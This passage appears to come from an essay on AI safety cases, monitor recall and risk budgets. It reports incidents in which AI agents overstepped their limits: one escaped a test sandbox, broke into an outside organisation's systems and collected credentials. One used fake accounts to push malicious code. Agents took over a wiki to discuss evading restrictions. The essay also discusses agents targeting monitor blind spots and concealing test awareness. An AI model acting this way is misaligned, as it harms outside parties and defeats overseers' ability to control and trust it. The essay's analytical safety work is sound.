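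That calculation is pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. Discarding 43% of the 300,000 tasks would leave a limit of about 1 in 57,000.

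cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A suspicious model might be more careful because it expects someone to be watching, or more reckless because it thinks the consequences aren't real. Without knowing the direction, a developer can't tell whether the measured rate is too low or too high, so it can't simply apply a correction factor.

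Removing transcripts in which a model mentions a test would miss cases where the model recognises the test but doesn't say so. In the tests that IAPS cites, Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor. The developer would see fewer signs of suspicion even though the model had become better at recognising tests.

Test awareness affects measurements of a monitor's recall less directly, because testers don't have to wait for the model to misbehave on its own. They can instruct it to attack, or write the harmful actions themselves. But if the model doesn't try its best when told to attack, its attacks could be weaker than real ones, and the monitor's recall would look too high.

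Realistic tests help with both problems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with simulated deployment, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. A company can also measure behaviour in a limited deployment on real work, where the model may suspect less often that it is being tested. But the company needs a monitor to find harmful actions there, so it must also know how many the monitor misses on real traffic.

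### Estimating misses on real traffic

In March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitor missed on real traffic, even though it was already monitoring nearly all of its internal coding work. People can check the tasks that the monitor flags, but nobody knows which of the unflagged tasks to check.

By October, OpenAI was testing its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and auditing current internal traffic. The recorded incidents are real, but there may be few of them. Catching 30 out of 30 would show only that a monitor's miss rate is below about 10%. Recorded incidents may also be easier to detect than others, because somebody has already noticed them. The developer can simulate as many attacks as it likes, but they may not resemble real ones.

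An audit of current traffic avoids both problems, but auditing tasks at random is very unlikely to catch harm that is rare. Auditors can do much better by starting with tasks that scored just below the alarm threshold. With the invented monitor described earlier and a 1% false alarm rate, about 4.7 harmful actions a year go unflagged, and about 45% of these are among the 1% of tasks closest below the threshold. Reviewing that 1% still means checking 100,000 tasks a year, which is probably a job for a stronger monitor. This kind of audit would also miss any harmful action that the first monitor rates as completely harmless.

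UK AISI estimated how often its monitor missed models cheating in tests, using examples that people had found by hand. It reports the cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed other cases. If such a monitor flags 90 real cases and misses 10% of all cases, the true number is 100. But if people and the monitor both find obvious cheating more easily, the estimated miss rate and the corrected total will both be too low.

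Developers can reduce this bias by comparing the monitor with a second detection method that works differently. OpenAI has had reasoning models search real conversations for user reactions that suggest something went wrong, including cases where the users didn't realise it themselves. Suppose a method like this finds 20 harmful actions, the monitor finds 80 in the same traffic, and 16 appear on both lists. If the two methods are independent, the monitor's recall is about 16 ÷ 20, or 80%, and the total number of harmful actions is about 80 ÷ 0.8, or 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

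The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose half of all harmful actions are obvious, and the monitor catches all of those and 60% of the subtle ones, so its recall is 80%. If the second method finds only obvious cases, the monitor will have caught every one of them, and its recall will be estimated at 100%. Finding more obvious cases would make the developer more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

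## When does dividing a risk target among components mislead?

Every calculation so far starts from a list of ways harm can happen, and a risk budget covers only what is on that list. In 2026, Anthropic's security tests went wrong in a way that no such list seems to have included.

### Failures that nobody listed

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Anthropic ran such exercises with a testing company, Irregular, and told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model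 got into a real organisation's systems. The models exploited weak passwords and services that required no login. Two of the three organisations didn't notice until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm.

Multiplying the accuracies of Anthropic's safeguards would not have revealed this risk. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, so the recall of those safeguards was irrelevant. The models also had instructions to attack, so the rate of attempts was close to one per task by design. The risk therefore depended on whether the test environment was isolated. Anthropic has since said that it relied mainly on one line of defence, the environment's configuration, when it needed several, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) in *Anthropic详解7·30安全事件* (2026).

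Adding isolation to the budget as another component would have helped only partly. Suppose someone had assumed that isolation fails in one of every 100,000 test runs. They would have expected one or two failures in the roughly 141,000 runs that Anthropic first searched. But a wrong setting exposes every run that uses it, so the failures occur together and could number in the hundreds.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that even the first count of incidents was too low, because the search missed a set of transcripts with internet access that contained a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed some. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

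Defenders of risk budgets can reply that the fault here was in the list, not the arithmetic. The remedy would be the thorough search for hazards that Feakins and colleagues find lacking in AI safety cases. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that traces an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting forward to possible harms, and traces harms back to the conditions that would make them possible. An analyst who started from "a model damages another company's systems" would find that this requires a model that attacks, safeguards that are off and a network connection. A capture-the-flag test supplies the first two on purpose, so the network connection is an obvious thing to check, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

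A developer can also hold back part of the target for paths that nobody has listed. Suppose four of a company's last ten incidents came through unlisted paths. If that pattern continued, the listed paths would account for 60% of the risk, so they should get only 60% of the target. This correction is weak because it is based on incidents common enough to have happened already, while the budget is mainly meant to prevent ones that haven't. Jackson and colleagues know of no objective test for when a set of scenarios is complete enough.

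### Parts that work in systems that fail

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, agree that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between components that work correctly. They list Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Ariane 5 rocket among accidents that are either of this type or of a mixed type, where a faulty component triggers a failure of the whole system.

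Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. It used guidance software from Ariane 4, and a number related to its horizontal speed grew too large for the space the software reserved for it. This could not have happened on Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the number small, so a failure rate based on Ariane 4's flights would have looked very low. The backup computer ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason.

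Something similar could happen with an AI monitor. For example, an agent might be moving customer records to a new database and deleting the old copies in batches, as planned. Halfway through a batch, it tries to use a password without permission. The monitor correctly flags this, and an automatic control ends the task within a second. This counts as a success in the formula coverage × recall × response, even though the old records are gone and the new ones are incomplete.

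Anthropic's fourth incident was of the mixed type. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the task impossible. The model noticed and tried to abort, but a second misconfiguration made the abort command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. Then it explored its surroundings, found a way out to the internet and got into an outside organisation's machine, which it said it believed was part of the exercise. There it found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it used up its text allowance.

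None of these faults would have done much damage alone. With a working abort command, the model would probably have stopped at the first obstacle, and without a way out it could only have kept failing. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) similarly attributes the OpenAI models' breach of Hugging Face to a combination of factors, including wide freedom to choose methods and training that rewards persistence. He objects to accounts that treat the agents' autonomy as the cause.

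Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and map which parts of the system control which others. They then ask how each control action could cause a loss if it came at the wrong time, stopped too soon or never came. In the database example, the control action "end the task" causes a loss if it comes between deleting the old records and checking the new ones, so the analysis requires the agent to finish that check before deleting anything. No accuracy figure for the monitor could replace this requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

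A safety case can divide a system into parts and still examine how they interact. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) advises developers to argue first that each subsystem, such as an agent together with its monitor, is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then to look for ways in which several subsystems could cause one together. The second step grows quickly with the number of subsystems, since ten of them form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The first step is still worth doing. Bloomfield and Rushby concentrate on component failures in their report because current AI components are unreliable enough to cause many failures on their own.

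### Failure rates borrowed from hardware

A valve might stick once in 3,000 uses because of wear, dirt or chance, and engineers can measure that rate. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that measuring failure rates this way doesn't carry over to AI. Software fails systematically, meaning that a given fault produces the same failure whenever the conditions for it arise, and only a design change removes it. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety as if failures were random, and also unhelpful, because the figure would not help anyone find the design fault. She thinks AI models have this problem to a greater degree because they are larger, more complex and less predictable.

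Her other objection concerns what counts as a failure. In safety engineering, safety means preventing harm, including harm from a system that does exactly what its makers intended. A budget that counts only departures from the specification would omit such harm. For example, if a company told its agent to cut costs and the agent lawfully cancelled a maintenance contract that kept a plant safe, the budget could count no component failures.

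A systematic fault can still have a meaningful rate, though, because the situations that trigger it may arise at random. Suppose a monitor misses every harmful action written in one obscure programming language and catches all others. If 1% of harmful actions use that language, the miss rate is 1%, even though nothing about the monitor is random. The rate holds only while that share stays the same.

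Khlaaf's proposal partly addresses this. She wants developers to define an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A measured rate can be useful within a narrow, stable domain. But she argues that general-purpose models have so many possible applications that assessing their risk has become intractable, and this objection is harder to answer.

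The rate at which a model exceeds its intended scope can be high in an unfavourable setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, with effects on real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. This incident is separate from Anthropic's four because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Nobody could apply its rate of about one in five to ordinary office work, or a rate from office work to a test like this one.

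### A system that chooses when to fail

Averages are also unreliable when the system decides which situations arise. A monitor's overall miss rate is an average over the kinds of harmful action, weighted by how common each kind is. For accidents, these weights are roughly stable and a developer can estimate them. But a scheming agent can choose to attempt only the kind that the monitor misses most often.

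Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of harmful action, and the monitor always catches 99 of them and never the last. If the agent in the invented deployment misbehaves at random, 1% of its harmful actions get through, which meets the company's limit of one serious harm per century. If the agent knows which kind the monitor misses and uses only that kind, all of its harmful actions get through, and the company should expect a serious harm every year. The monitor is the same in both cases, so a fixed miss rate of 1% has no clear meaning for an agent that can choose actions the monitor misses. A fixed rate of harmful actions is similarly unclear for an agent that waits for the right moment, because it may attempt nothing until an attempt is worthwhile.

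One answer is to base the budget on the worst kind instead of the average, and to have testers search for that kind. This makes the requirement much stricter, and it works only if the testers are at least as good as the agent at finding blind spots.

Random checks are another solution. If the company closely examines a random quarter of all tasks, each attempt has a 25% chance of detection whatever the agent tries, because the company's random selection sets that rate. This holds only if the agent doesn't know which tasks the company will examine and the examination has no blind spots.

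A model's behaviour can depend on what it concludes about its situation even if it isn't scheming. In the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed, all the models saw signs that their targets were real. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.7 recognised this and kept attacking, while Mythos 5 argued itself out of that conclusion, citing a system date in 2026 as proof that it was in a simulation. The newest of the three, an unreleased test model, stopped.

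Newer models behaved better in the UK institute's tests, but this may not be progress. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why the results improved. The models may have been better trained, or they may have been more aware of being in a test.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons, when scientists had expected about 6. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, but it contributed a great deal. The mistake was in their model, so more careful arithmetic would not have corrected it.

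Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew the general lesson in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculated risk is the risk given that the argument behind it is sound. The full risk is

P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a safety case calculates a risk of one in a million. There is a 1% chance that its model is wrong, and if it is wrong, the risk is 1%. The total is

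0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101,

or about one in 10,000. That is roughly 100 times the calculated figure, and about 99% of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. The smaller the calculated risk, the less it matters:

| Calculated risk | Total risk if the model has a 1% chance of being wrong | Total risk if it has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
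| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 9,100 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

Errors in the cautious direction can't make up for this, because if the true risk is lower than one in a million, the calculation was too high by at most one in a million.

How much the problem matters depends on the target. RobotCorp, the imaginary robot maker, accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months. A 1% chance that its model is wrong, combined with a 1% risk of such harm if it is, would use up the whole target and leave no room for component failures. The invented deployment has a looser target of one serious harm per century. If there is a 1% chance that its safeguards don't work at all, it should expect one serious harm about every 50 years, which is twice the limit but not hopelessly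 far from it.

Nobody can measure the chance that an argument is wrong, but a small estimate isn't credible by default, because errors in published arguments are fairly common. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct their proof about debate, and the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues has the wrong term in its equation for the risk without an assistant. Neither error made a deployed system unsafe, but experts who were trying to be careful missed both.

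A developer can look for a second, independent argument, and can also limit the damage if the model is wrong, for example by giving the agent fewer permissions or releasing it to a few users first. If that lowered the risk under a wrong model from 1% to 0.1%, the total risk would fall from about one in 10,000 to about one in 91,000.

### Assuring the system around the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, would go further. They distinguish "safe AI", which tries to make the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", which treats the model as an untrusted black box and surrounds it with checks. They consider aligning opaque models intractable, so they would rely instead on external monitors, diverse components, partitions between parts of the system and several layers of defence to prevent any single failure from causing an accident.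 They want the innermost checks to be, as far as possible, conventional software that engineers fully understand. They aim for strong assurance of the whole system with only weak assumptions about the AI.

In the invented deployment, this would mean lowering *s*, the chance that an unstopped harmful action causes serious harm. The agent attempts 100 harmful actions a year, and *s* is 1 in 100. If automatic backups and restrictions on the agent's permissions cut *s* to 1 in 10,000, the company should expect 0.01 serious harms a year, exactly its limit, even without a monitor. It would not need to know any miss rate, but it would still need a rough upper bound on the number of attempts.

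For a system with a specific purpose, Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to identify the possible harms, quantify them and derive how dependable the system must be, which is the same backward calculation used in a risk budget. They object to relying on the AI for much of that dependability. Zanolini's tests with payments provide some evidence for their preference. An ordinary program that compared the payment details stopped attacks that no vote among AI models could stop.

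Bloomfield and Rushby's approach works best when the task is narrow. They concede that for a general assistant that writes software or does research, it is hard to specify what a correct result is, let alone check for one. If a task needs AI, checking the result probably does too. They ask for AI checkers that are diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they check. Using AI checkers would raise the questions about recall again, and suitable ones are hard to find because models share errors.

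Anthropic's incidents are also evidence against relying too heavily on the safeguards around a model, because the isolation of the test environment was a conventional safeguard and it failed. Anthropic responded by adding layers. 凤凰网 reports that the company moved its riskiest internal security tests to stronger isolation and now has unreleased models try to escape, so that engineers can fix the weaknesses this exposes. A review of recent internal tests found no model that had crossed the boundary of Anthropic's own sandbox, but it found configuration errors that models had exploited. As models become more capable, the surrounding system increasingly has to withstand deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

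### Where does the system end?

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), a November post by a doctoral student in safety assurance, describes the two usual first steps in assuring a system. Engineers draw a boundary around the parts they are responsible for, and they specify the conditions in which the system will operate. They miss some risks if the boundary is too narrow, and have to answer for things they can't control if it is too wide.

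Long argues that for highly capable AI, these steps immediately run into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, a field that studies what agents, goals and beliefs are and how to describe them precisely. He concludes that it isn't clear how to apply the methods of safety engineering to such systems or whether they work.

A recent case illustrates the worry about boundaries. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a little-known German wiki during a web research task and used it as a message board. According to Muncaster, an outside group counted about 18,000 posts, in which the agents shared answers and discussed ways around their restrictions. A boundary drawn around the agents and their tools would have excluded the wiki, even though it had become part of how they worked. The agents had also changed their operating conditions. Older methods had no reason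 to allow for this, because a component such as a valve can't change the conditions it operates in.

Safety assurance also usually focuses on harm from intended use rather than from adversaries, as Long points out. A scheming agent is an adversary inside the system being assessed.

Engineers don't need a theory of agency to disconnect a network or revoke a password. Such restrictions would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. They protect less well against an agent that can find routes its developers haven't thought of, and no calculation in a safety case can yet show when an agent has become able to do that. Engineers have often learned to make a technology safe by studying its accidents, long before they had a full theory of it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some learning of this kind for new technologies, but not where a failure would be irreversible.

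### What rough numbers are still good for

An estimate can be too uncertain to prove that a system is safe but still show where it is weak. In an earlier example, half of the harmful actions that got through had never reached the monitor, and 30% had reached it but gone unflagged. If the harmful-action rate were 100 times the estimate, the total risk would be 100 times higher, but missing coverage would still account for half of it. Errors in the number of tasks, the harmful-action rate or the chance of serious harm don't affect the comparison if they change the risk from every path by the same factor. But if the shares themselves were wrong, and the monitor missed twice as many actions as the company thought, low recall would replace missing coverage as the biggest problem.

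In a paper that the nonprofit SaferAI published in September 2026, Jackson and colleagues say the standard of evidence for a risk estimate should depend on how the estimate will be used. A lower bound or a rough direction may be enough to decide which safeguard to improve. To decide whether a system stays below a risk threshold, a developer needs cautious assumptions and an upper bound, and an incomplete list of scenarios can't provide one.

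Several of the questions they leave open bear directly on risk budgets:

- **How detailed should a risk model be?** More steps can represent reality better, but each needs an estimate. Participants in their workshop doubted that current data justify much complexity, and detailed figures can look more accurate than they are.
- **How can anyone validate it?** Without past catastrophes to compare it with, developers can still test parts of a model, for instance by comparing its estimates with trials of how much an AI assistant helps novice hackers. They can also check whether its ranking of risks survives changes in the inputs.
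- **Who should supply the missing estimates?** Few people know both AI and fields such as biological weapons well. Language models can stand in for experts, but then the same kind of system is both the source of the estimate and its subject.
- **Who should build the model and who should check it?** Some participants wanted developers to produce a basic version and independent evaluators to challenge it. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not also audit that developer.

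The workshop's most practical suggestion was to record every assumption behind a risk model, with the evidence for it, and to revise the model whenever an assumption fails as well as on fixed dates. For Anthropic's security tests, one entry would have been that the test network had no internet connection, which an engineer could have checked by trying to load a web page.
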